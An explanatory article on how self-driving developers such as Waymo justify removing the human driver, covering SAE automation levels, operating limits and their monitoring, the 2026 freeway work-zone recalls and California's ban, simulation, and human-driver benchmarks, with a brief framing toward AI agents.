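# How self-driving developers justify deployment, and what carries over to AI agents

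## Levels of driving automation and who is responsible at each

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose own hardware and software do the driving, at least in some places and for part of a trip. By autumn 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was carrying passengers in more than a dozen American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

Before a developer removes the human driver, it has to convince itself, and often a regulator, that the vehicle is safe enough. No single test can show this, so developers combine limits on where and when the vehicle may drive, simulation, miles on real roads, arrangements for taking over when something goes wrong, a written argument called a safety case, and records of what happens after deployment. AI agents are AI models that use software tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing code or issuing payments. Their developers face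 a similar decision about when to let a system act alone, and some of the practices used for self-driving vehicles may carry over.

The first question is what the human still has to do while the system is on, and the usual answer is a number from 0 to 5. The numbers come from J3016, a standard that the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014 and revised in 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

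### The basic terms

The definitions below follow the 2021 text, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

The *driving task*, which engineers call the dynamic driving task, is the real-time work of driving in traffic: steering, braking, accelerating, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time.

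An *automated driving system* (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform all of that task for a sustained time. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the makers designed the system to work, including the roads, weather, speeds and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to drive only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

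*Fallback* is what happens when the system fails or leaves its ODD. Either a person takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a stop. The stable, stopped state after a successful stop is called the *minimal risk condition*. Ideally the vehicle stops on the hard shoulder, but it may stop in a traffic lane if it can't reach anywhere safer.

### Three questions for each level

Most of the levels differ in who steers and brakes, who watches the road, and who acts when something fails. Levels 4 and 5 differ in their operational design domain (ODD).

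| Level | Steers and brakes | Watches the road | Acts when something fails | Limited to an ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system: the system does one of steering or speed | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person, after a takeover request | Yes |
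| 4, high | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5, full | System | System | System | No |

The biggest change is between levels 2 and 3, where the machine takes over watching the road. SAE uses the term "automated driving system" only from level 3 upwards, and calls levels 1 and 2 "driver support". Level 5 removes the operational design domain (ODD) but leaves the three answers unchanged. The system can drive wherever a typically skilled person could, though it may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm.

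### One failure at three levels

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h, about 30 metres per second, in the middle lane of a motorway when its forward radar fails.

At level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even when the feature is steering. The feature may show a fault message and switch off in the same instant, or it may give no warning at all. The driver gets no extra time to take over, so they must already be watching the road. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explains in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise does not guarantee an alert when something goes wrong. This is why Super Cruise uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

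If a radar fails at level 3, an example SAE International uses, the ADS detects the fault, issues a takeover request, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the person puts down whatever they were reading. The person does not have to watch the road beforehand but must be "receptive". SAE compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without listening for one. They must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even if no request comes. SAE does not specify the time more precisely than "several seconds", and how long people need is a question for experiments.

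At level 3, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), but is not expected to handle sudden emergencies. If another car cuts in sharply, the automated driving system (ADS) has to respond. Wendling said that handing over the driving when there is no time to spare "doesn't make sense", and that German law already reflected this.

If the person never responds, a separate function may stop the vehicle in its lane and turn on the hazard lights. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and doesn't count it when assigning a level. Some level 3 systems can also pull onto an empty shoulder unaided, but they remain at level 3 because they may still need the person where there is no shoulder, such as on some bridges.

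At level 4 nobody in the car has to do anything, and the person in the driver's seat may be asleep. After a failure, the ADS must still be able to bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. Depending on the failure and the conditions, the car may leave the traffic lanes before stopping or stop in its current path. SAE's examples include a spare computing module and a backup power supply, and in one example the car also calls for help. If the backup power fails too, the ADS can no longer act, and the car may have only a failure mitigation strategy that stops it where it is.

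In this scheme, responsibility means the job that the design gives each party. A level 3 user who has dozed off is still responsible for answering the takeover request. SAE states that these roles are technical, not legal, so national law determines who pays after a crash.

### What a level does not measure

Self-driving developers generally define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), Waymo's account of its own method, takes the underlying definitions from ISO 26262, a 2018 vehicle safety standard. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a frequent scrape and a very rare fatal crash may both deserve attention. *Unreasonable risk* is risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safety measures are in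 place.

SAE International's levels do not account for the probability or severity of harm, so they do not show whether a vehicle is safe, and SAE does not claim that they do. For example, if a supposed level 4 system sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, it can be described as level 3 instead, but this does not show that it is unsafe.

A higher level does not mean a harder engineering problem. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more capable technology. The division of roles and the operational design domain (ODD) are independent, so a description of a feature at levels 1 through 4 must give both the level and the ODD.

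There is also no test that determines a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns it based on what the feature is designed to do. A level 4 prototype is still level 4 when a test driver sits behind the wheel ready to intervene, and a system designed for level 5 is still level 5 if it meets one road it cannot handle. The level is therefore weak evidence of performance, but it determines which claim the developer has to support. At level 2, the developer has to show that drivers will keep watching, and at level 3, that people will respond to a takeover request in time. At level 4, the developer cannot rely on a human to step in, so it has to show that the vehicle can bring itself to a stop.

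### The ladder objection

A long-standing complaint about the levels is that they look like a ranking. The numbers run from 0 to 5 and the names from "partial" to "full", so people may think that each level is better than the one below and that a level 2 car is close to driving itself.

SAE International rejects this reading, saying that the levels are categories and imply no order of merit or of deployment. But the same document also gives the objection some support. In it, SAE lists a "step-wise progression through the levels" among the committee's changes to an earlier German scheme, and concedes that the scale combines two independent axes for simplicity.

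The confusion about level 2 is the more serious problem, because it seems to have played a part in fatal crashes. Covington (2026), a law firm's review of US vehicle regulation, describes two reports on fatal crashes of vehicles using level 2 systems, released in March 2026 by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. The board blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation, and it asked for federal safety rules for level 2 systems. Two crashes cannot show how common the mistake is, or that the numbering caused it. Product names and advertising are at least as plausible a cause.

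In her interview with SAE International, Wendling replied that J3016 is a convention that could have been different, but that it is comprehensive and consistent, and critics would lack the vocabulary to argue about it if it didn't exist. It is also an engineering standard and was never really aimed at the public. She was firmest about "Level 2-Plus", a label some suppliers use for advanced driver support, saying, "There are no in-betweens!" If the person must keep paying attention because the system sometimes gets things wrong, it is not an automated driving system (ADS).

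That reply seems right for engineers and lawyers, because fractional levels would blur a useful line between "you are driving" and "you are not". It helps car buyers less, because levels 2 and 3 can look the same from the driver's seat. In both, the car steers and controls its own speed. The levels differ in who is watching the road, and Wendling admitted that her committee, with help from professional graphics staff, had found no correct way to draw that.

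Wendling also argued that makers have good reason not to cheat, because a company that sold a level 2 feature as level 3 would face serious liability and competitors eager to point it out. But these risks don't discourage a company from keeping a very capable system at level 2, where the driver still has to catch every mistake, even when the system performs well enough that the driver stops looking.

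### What was on the road in late 2026

The automation that ordinary car buyers encounter is Level 2, which includes Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The word "Supervised" matters legally and practically, because the owner remains the driver throughout.

Level 3 has been much less common. The best-known example is Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in December 2021 for slow motorway traffic.

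Level 4 mostly means robotaxis, and Waymo's service is the clearest case. Its remote staff can give a car information and direction, but according to Favarò and colleagues the staff do not drive it, so the ADS keeps the whole driving task. The service reached 14 cities when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened at the start of September (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public in Denver*). At first the company let people in gradually from a sign-up list (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio opened to anyone with the app on 14 October, the date of Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

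The ODD varies between cities in ways that a count of them doesn't show. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, freeways were still off limits to public riders. A post that month in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) described driverless freeway testing, which had not yet begun, as the last step before offering those routes. The boundaries also change often. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

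Tesla also runs a ride-hailing service, Robotaxi. According to Lambert, its whole Houston area was about the same size as Waymo's October addition. The size of a service area doesn't show the level of automation, and neither does the presence of an employee in a front seat, who may be supervising a level 2 feature or testing a level 4 one.

### Approval before sale, or self-certification

Whether a company may put such a vehicle on the road depends on the country. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and others apply UN vehicle regulations under a 1958 agreement. Manufacturers there need type approval, which means an authority checks the type of vehicle against the rules before the first sale. The other participating countries then recognise that approval, as Inside Global Tech (2026), a law blog, explains. UN Regulation No. 185 is the new regulation for automated driving, and a parallel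 text, GTR No. 26, binds a country only once that country writes the rules into its own law. The United States has no approval stage. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) steps in afterwards with investigations and recalls. Those standards cover things like brakes and windscreen wipers; as of May 2026 no federal rule set a minimum for how well an ADS must drive. A developer can therefore start sooner in America, but the public depends more on the regulator noticing trouble early. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the developer Avride after reports of crashes in Texas, according to Covington. States can also require permits. Waymo needed one to expand in California, and it announced on 14 August that the state's Public Utilities Commission had agreed (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo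 announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles*, 2026).

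## Setting operating limits and detecting when a vehicle leaves them

An operational design domain (ODD) might be summarized as "freeways in good weather", but a computer can't check a description that vague. Someone has to decide what counts as a freeway, how much rain is too much, and what the car should do when that much rain falls.

### From a list of conditions to measurable limits

The developer lists the attributes of the environment that could matter, sets a measurable limit for each, decides how the vehicle will sense that attribute, and decides what the vehicle will do near and beyond the limit.

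Developers can start the list from a published taxonomy. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published one in 2020 as PAS 1883, and an international standard, ISO 34503, followed in 2023. Both sort the attributes into three groups. *Scenery* is the road and its surroundings, including lanes, junctions, tunnels, and temporary structures such as road works. *Environmental conditions* include weather, dust, smoke, light and radio connectivity. *Dynamic elements* are other traffic and the vehicle's own movement.

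These taxonomies work as checklists. A developer who uses one is less likely to overlook tunnels, but still has to find out how much rain its sensors can handle. The developer also needs a default for anything not on the list, such as a parade or a burst water main. The cautious default is to treat it as outside the operating limits, but this only helps if the vehicle can detect that something unusual is there.

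The table works through five attributes for an imaginary robotaxi that uses motorways. The numbers are illustrative.

| Attribute | Limit | How the vehicle senses it | Near the limit | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain rate | 7.6 mm per hour | Rain sensor, weaker lidar returns, weather service | Slow down and accept no new motorway trips | Leave at the next exit |
| Fog visibility | 200 m at 110 km/h, 100 m at 70 km/h | Distance at which cameras and lidar first detect mapped objects | Slow to 70 km/h as visibility falls towards 200 m | Below 100 m, slow further and leave at the next exit |
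| Road type | Mapped motorways and connecting streets | Position on the map, checked against signs and lane markings | Choose a route that stays on mapped roads | Return to a mapped road or stop somewhere safe |
| Speed | 110 km/h | Wheel sensors and satellite positioning | Stop accelerating | Brake gently back to the limit |
| Work zones | No driving in closed lanes | Published closures, plus cones, signs and work vehicles in view | Slow down and move away from the closure | Slow sharply, leave the lane if there is a safe way out, otherwise stop and call for help |

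The fog and speed limits depend on each other, because the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. Stopping distance is *vt + v²/2a*, where *v* is speed, *t* is the delay before braking and *a* is the deceleration. At 30 metres per second (about 110 km/h), with a one-second delay and wet-road braking of 4 m/s², the car needs about 143 metres, so a 200-metre visibility limit leaves some margin. At 70 km/h the stopping distance falls to about 67 metres, so 100 metres of visibility may be enough. A developer whose radar works well in fog could argue for lower visibility limits, but would have to show that the radar also detects a stationary object in the lane.

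The rain limit has a weaker basis. It is set at 7.6 mm per hour, which meteorologists often use as the boundary between moderate and heavy rain. That makes it easy to compare with weather records, but no sensor stops working at exactly that rate.

Leaving the motorway also takes time. A car travelling at 110 km/h needs almost three minutes to reach an exit 5 km away. Either the car has to decide to leave while the rain is still within the limit, or the developer has to show that the system can handle three more minutes of worsening weather.

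Speed is the easiest of the five to check, because the vehicle measures it directly many times a second. Work zones are probably the hardest, because crews move cones overnight, lay them out differently from site to site, and don't always keep to the published schedule.

### Designed for, approved for, and present now

People use "ODD" for three different things. Strictly, it means the conditions that developers designed the system for. People also use it for the conditions approved for a particular software release in a particular city, which are usually narrower. For example, Waymo's public service in Dallas opened without the freeways that its cars already used elsewhere. The third use is for the conditions the vehicle is in at a given moment, which may match neither the design nor the approval.

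A flood in April 2026 shows why the distinction matters. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that Waymo submitted to the agency, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo responded the same day by changing the "approved scope of operation". Using weather-related controls and changes to its maps, it kept cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It could do this at once for all 3,791 affected vehicles, long before it had a final remedy. A developer can narrow an approval in an afternoon, while improving what the system can handle may take months. (Widening an approval needs new evidence, and is part of the release decision.)

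The approval can also come from a regulator, whose limits may be tighter than the company's own.

Crash records don't always distinguish between these meanings. The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA include a field called "Within ODD". In one from February 2026, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the entry is "Yes" for a driverless Waymo that was changing lanes on a freeway. The company supplies this answer, so an investigator can learn from it how the company classifies the conditions, but not whether the car had identified them correctly at the time.

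### Monitoring the limits while driving

*Run-time monitoring* means comparing current conditions with the approved limits throughout the drive. A monitor can fail to detect that the car has left its limits, so the car keeps driving, or it can raise a false alarm while the car is still within them. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose one stretch of freeway in 1,000 has a closed lane. A monitor detects 99% of the closures and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the clear stretches. Over 100,000 stretches, it will catch 99 of the 100 closures and raise about 500 false alarms on the 99,900 clear stretches. Roughly five alarms in six will be false, even though both error rates look small.

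Whether that is acceptable depends on what the car does after an alarm. If it stops in a live lane every time, the 500 needless stops could be more dangerous than the one missed closure. If it slows a little and checks again, false alarms do much less harm, and the developer can use a more sensitive monitor. The table has a separate "near the limit" column for this reason.

The conditions a car detects can also change within seconds, because fog comes in patches and a parked lorry can briefly hide a row of cones. A monitor that judges each moment separately will keep switching in and out of its warning state, so engineers commonly make that state easier to enter than to leave. For instance, the car might slow down when visibility falls below 200 metres but speed up again only after a full minute above 250.

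The limits should change with the state of the vehicle. A car that has lost its forward radar can't safely drive through fog as thick as it could when the radar worked.

A harder problem arises when the monitor relies on the same cameras and software as the driving system. If the software does not recognize a row of cones as a closure, the car will drive through it and the monitor will not raise an alert. The remedy is a source of information that can fail independently, such as a highway agency's list of closures or a report from another car. These sources also have gaps. For example, an agency's list will not include a crash that happened two minutes ago.

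### Deriving the limits from data

Setting limits one attribute at a time produces a box that allows every combination of values within those limits, including the heaviest permitted rain at the highest permitted speed. With five attributes divided into four bands each, the box contains 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A test fleet may have driven through only a fraction of them, and the untested combinations, such as heavy rain at night beside a work zone, may well be the most dangerous.

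Engineers can instead start from the driving records. They divide the records into short stretches, label each with its conditions, and note whether the system made a serious error, such as losing track of the vehicle ahead. They then set the operating limits to include only combinations of conditions where they can be confident the error rate is low enough.

If the system made no errors in *n* independent stretches, the upper 95% confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 for a combination of conditions, the developer needs about 30,000 error-free stretches in that combination. A combination with only 500 error-free stretches has an upper bound of 0.6%, so it stays outside the limits.

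A statistical model can reduce the amount of data needed by using data from similar conditions, for example estimating performance in heavy rain at dusk from performance in heavy rain in daylight. This assumes that performance changes gradually between conditions, which is doubtful for something like a camera lens that works until water covers it. Records come mostly from conditions that the developer already allowed, so they can show that a limit is too generous but provide little evidence about performance beyond it.

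Developers could also refine the limits by treating the conditions as a probability distribution. A fixed limit permits driving in 7.5 mm of rain per hour and forbids it in 7.7, although neither the sensors nor the forecast is that precise. The developer could instead estimate the probability that the rain will exceed the limit at some point in the trip, and refuse the trip if that probability is above, say, 1%.

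Distributions also show how much each condition adds to the total risk. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of how often each occurs multiplied by the failure rate in it. Imagine a car that fails once per million kilometres in ordinary weather and 100 times per million in heavy rain:

- If 2% of its driving is in heavy rain, the total is 0.98 + 2, or about 3 failures per million kilometres. Two-thirds of the risk comes from 2% of the driving.
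- In a wetter city where the share is 10%, the total is 0.9 + 10, or about 11.

Even with the same car and software, a good average in one city is weak evidence for the other. The average can also hide a very high risk in one condition if most of the kilometres are easy. A developer who uses distributions therefore still needs to limit the risk in each condition.

Waymo responded to the flood by setting a practical limit of this type. It excluded times and places with an elevated risk of flooding, rather than waiting until a car encountered water. Its filing does not give a figure for the risk threshold.

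### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). A year later, the state had barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways.

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one of its cars in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more on 19 April, failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled known closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the system may have failed to recognise the work zone, prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards,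 or both.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. For a robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet, a recall like this is mostly a software update and a public filing. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June. The return was apparently gradual, since on 29 July Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still described it as beginning.

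The remedy didn't prevent eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo made an update intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the November recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones.

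Those three appear to be the cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, but the dates conflict. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* puts the Route 101 entries on 5 November. The filing's date of 9 November looks more likely, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places them in the previous week. The date matters because the cars would not yet have had the latest update on 5 November. They had it by 9 November, so the later date would mean the update did not prevent the entries.

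The following day, by both Potter's and Rivers's accounts, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco met a traffic break, in which police cars drive slowly across the road to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to pass and went briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. A traffic break is about as difficult a limit as a car could face, because it may have no cones or signs, it appears on no map, and the only evidence of it is how a few police vehicles are moving.

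On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported. In a statement to KQED, the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

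The order became public on 17 November. It applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. Its freeway service had covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Trips on ordinary streets continued, and so did freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

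Two days later Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had not finished a remedy for it. The other concerned manual traffic control, in which police or other emergency workers direct traffic at an intersection. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had completed the update for the manual traffic control recall on 6 November.

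Press reports disagree on how many vehicles the November recalls covered. Rivers, citing the recall documents, gives 4,488, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet, with both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that at least one other report gave 3,871. That number is from the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation vehicles capable of driverless freeway trips, and was probably carried over by mistake. NHTSA (2026) gives the same number in its letter acknowledging the June recall.

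Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports, and pointed out that the Route 101 entries had caused no collisions or injuries. The company also cites a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. The DMV's concern about repetition seems stronger than this defense. Eleven entries without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per entry, because at that risk all eleven would still avoid a collision about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹). Even that calculation treats the entries as independent, which they weren't. Cars running the same software and encountering the same cones are likely to make the same mistake, which would explain why five cars entered closures on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. The average crash reduction over all of Waymo's driving is also weak evidence of how much danger a car poses to someone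 standing in a closed lane.

Federal investigators were examining a similar pattern with stopped school buses, where most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a fix.

An operating limit protects people only if the vehicle can recognise when it has crossed that limit. In Phoenix the cars missed the closure signs, so whatever the company had planned for them to do inside a work zone made no difference. For the November entries, Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting it to the DMV but linking to the recall filing. The vehicle must also respond correctly to what it recognises. In the flood the car detected the water and drove on, and at the intersection it recognised the officer's instruction but then acted as though it had expired.

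When a vehicle can't reliably detect a limit, the developer or regulator can replace it with a cruder one that the vehicle can detect. A Waymo may be unable to detect a closed lane, but it can use its map to determine whether it is on a freeway. Banning freeways therefore works where banning closed lanes had failed, but it also rules out many trips that would have been safe. The flood restrictions likewise gave up some safe trips in exchange for a limit the vehicle could detect.

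California's restriction was still in place at the last reports. On 30 November, Rivers wrote that Waymo was keeping its cars off highways while it worked on the closed-lane remedy. The DMV has said the restriction will stand until Waymo shows that its corrections work, meaning that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The department has given no date for a decision.

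## Testing in simulation

A developer that has repaired a fault, such as cars driving into coned-off lanes, can test the repair in simulation instead of waiting for the next real closure. It can send the new software past the same cones thousands of times, moving them a little each time, without putting a road crew at risk. Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver and billions of miles in virtual worlds. How useful the virtual miles are as evidence depends on how much of each scene comes from a recording, how much the computer generated, and how the developer scores the result.

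### From a recording to an invented scene

Suppose a test car is travelling at 12 metres per second (27 mph) when a parked van pulls out 30 metres ahead and stops across the lane. The safety driver brakes in time. The developer now has a recording it can use in several ways.

The simplest way to test software on a recorded drive is to *replay* the recording. Engineers feed the stored camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data to the software and check what it detects and when. The software's steering and braking commands have no effect, because the car's movements are fixed in the recording. Replay therefore provides good evidence about perception but very little about how the software would drive.

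To test the driving, engineers re-run the event with new software controlling a simulated car. If the new software brakes half a second earlier, the simulated car is soon in a place where the real cameras never were, so the simulator has to adjust the sensor data or produce new data. If the van just follows its recorded path, it may drive straight through a car that has stopped to let it out. Engineers can give the other road users behaviour models so that they react, but then part of the traffic is invented. Waymo re-runs large amounts of past driving and calls this a simulated deployment. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) say in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that this helps catch situations that an earlier release handled correctly and the new one does not.

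*Counterfactual simulation* estimates what would have happened if the safety driver had not braked. Engineers remove the intervention and simulate what the software would have done. The result can be sensitive to small differences. For example, if the software starts braking at 6 m/s² after 1.3 seconds, the car stops 2.4 metres short of the van, but if it starts after 1.6 seconds, the car hits the van at about 8.5 mph. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts 47 contacts in Waymo's Arizona driving, 29 of which happened only in simulation. Excluding those 29 would have given the software credit for the safety drivers' skill.

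*Designed scenarios* start from a description instead of an event. Engineers turn a description such as "a vehicle pulls out of a parking space" into ranges for speed, distance and angle, then choose a value from each range for each test. As with operating limits, there are too many combinations to test them all, so engineers pick representative cases. Kusano and colleagues built most of their scenarios from sensor data that staff recorded on a closed track. The drivers kept a safe distance, and engineers later moved the other vehicle or changed its speed in software until the situation became urgent. For cases too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as conflicts at high speed or with light rail, they simulated the sensors as well.

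A *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the sensors would receive next given what the car does, can generate the whole scene. Waymo adapted its model from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large set of videos, and made it produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can drive the simulated car along a new route, rearrange the road and the traffic, or type a description of the weather. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. World models help with the re-run problem because they can generate a plausible view when the simulated car strays far from the original route, where methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down.

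Other companies have similar systems. In 2025, the British developer Wayve introduced GAIA-2, which generates video for several camera views at once and lets engineers set the weather, road layout and positions of other vehicles. Nvidia's Cosmos, also from 2025, is a family of openly available world models that developers can adapt to their own vehicles.

A plausible scene may still be inaccurate, and Waymo's announcement gave no accuracy figures. Its demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac. Two months later, in the April flood, a real Waymo detected the water and drove on. Waymo hasn't published how many floods it had simulated by then or what its engineers did with the results, but the ability to generate a scene is weak evidence that the driving software can handle it.

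### An attentive driver as the benchmark

No driver could avoid every simulated crash, so the developer needs a standard for which ones were avoidable. Waymo has used a simulated human driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is sober, awake and always looking at the danger, which no real person manages all the time.

The main setting is how quickly NIEON responds. Traffic engineers have often used a fixed response time, such as 1.25 seconds for a driver who sees brake lights. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argued that no fixed time can be right for every situation, because people respond to surprise, which can build up quickly or slowly.

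They had annotators mark two moments in each recorded conflict. One was the first evidence that contradicted what the driver expected. Brake lights on an empty freeway would count, but the brake lights of a car approaching a red light would not. The other was the point at which the conflict had become obvious. In a rear-end conflict, they took this to be when the angle that the car ahead fills in the driver's view was growing by 0.05 radians per second. The time between the two moments is the *ramp-up time*, and a straight line fitted to the data gave:

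response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

NIEON responds after 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and after 1.57 seconds if the danger takes two seconds to become obvious. Both figures include the time to move a foot to the brake and the time for the car to start slowing.

The formula is based on 36 rear-end events, nearly all of them near-crashes, from a US project that recorded more than 3,000 people's everyday driving. The correlation was 0.55, so ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation between events. The team also compared the formula with average response times from four driving-simulator studies. It explained 62% of the differences between them, but for one study it predicted 2.36 seconds when the measured average was 3.16. These results are good evidence against using a single fixed response time, but weak support for comparisons that depend on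 a few tenths of a second.

Waymo makes the benchmark stricter in two other ways. It simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, whereas a real driver has to choose one maneuver. It also gives NIEON a faster response in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles.

A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 illustrates the benchmark's uses and limits. A Waymo hit a child who stepped out from behind an SUV near an elementary school during morning drop-off, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that the company's model predicted a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

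At a braking rate of 7 m/s², braking about 0.3 seconds earlier accounts for the difference between those two impact speeds. Engström's annotators could disagree by almost that much about when an event began without having to discuss it. So the 14 mph figure is a reasonable estimate, but it should come with a range.

The larger problem is that the comparison begins when the child appears. NIEON covers only how a driver responds from that point, but a careful driver might already have been passing parked cars outside a school more slowly than 17 mph. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) describes the ability to reproduce behaviour before a crash as the biggest change in NIEON's successor.

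Waymo (2026) introduced that successor, the Reference Driver or ReD, in June. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) details the joint work with Delft University of Technology from which it comes. The simulated driver repeatedly predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, assuming at first that the vehicle will obey traffic norms. When events depart from what the driver expects and prefers, a measure of surprise accumulates. Once this measure passes a threshold, the driver drops the current plan and searches for a better one, weighing the risk of a collision against factors such as losing speed, leaving the lane and braking harshly. The model therefore produces a manoeuvre as well as a response time.

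The researchers fitted ReD's settings by hand to two kinds of conflict: a car ahead braking, and an oncoming car crossing into the lane. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced how people responded to a third kind, in which a vehicle fails to give way at an intersection. This is better evidence of generality than NIEON's original fit to rear-end events, but none of the three conflicts involves a pedestrian. Waymo also describes ReD as fully automated and free of hand-coded rules, but in the research version the team programmed the relevant traffic norms separately for each scenario.

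Regulators use reference drivers too. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021 for level 3 motorway systems, contains two driver models that separate crashes a system should prevent from those it can't be expected to. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested how well these models represent competent and careful drivers. They concluded that the models need substantial improvement, partly because they don't reflect how urgent a situation is. The 2026 UN rules keep the "competent and careful human driver" as the comparison but don't prescribe a model. Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer should explain how it applies the idea, and no single approach counts as better. This avoids writing a poor model into law but makes it hard to compare two manufacturers' results.

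### Scoring thousands of scenarios

Before Waymo began driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix in 2022, Kusano and colleagues ran the software through more than 13,000 designed scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. They simulated NIEON in the same scenarios and compared it with the software on total collisions and on collisions likely to cause serious injury. A collision counted toward the second total if the predicted chance of serious injury was at least 5% for a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

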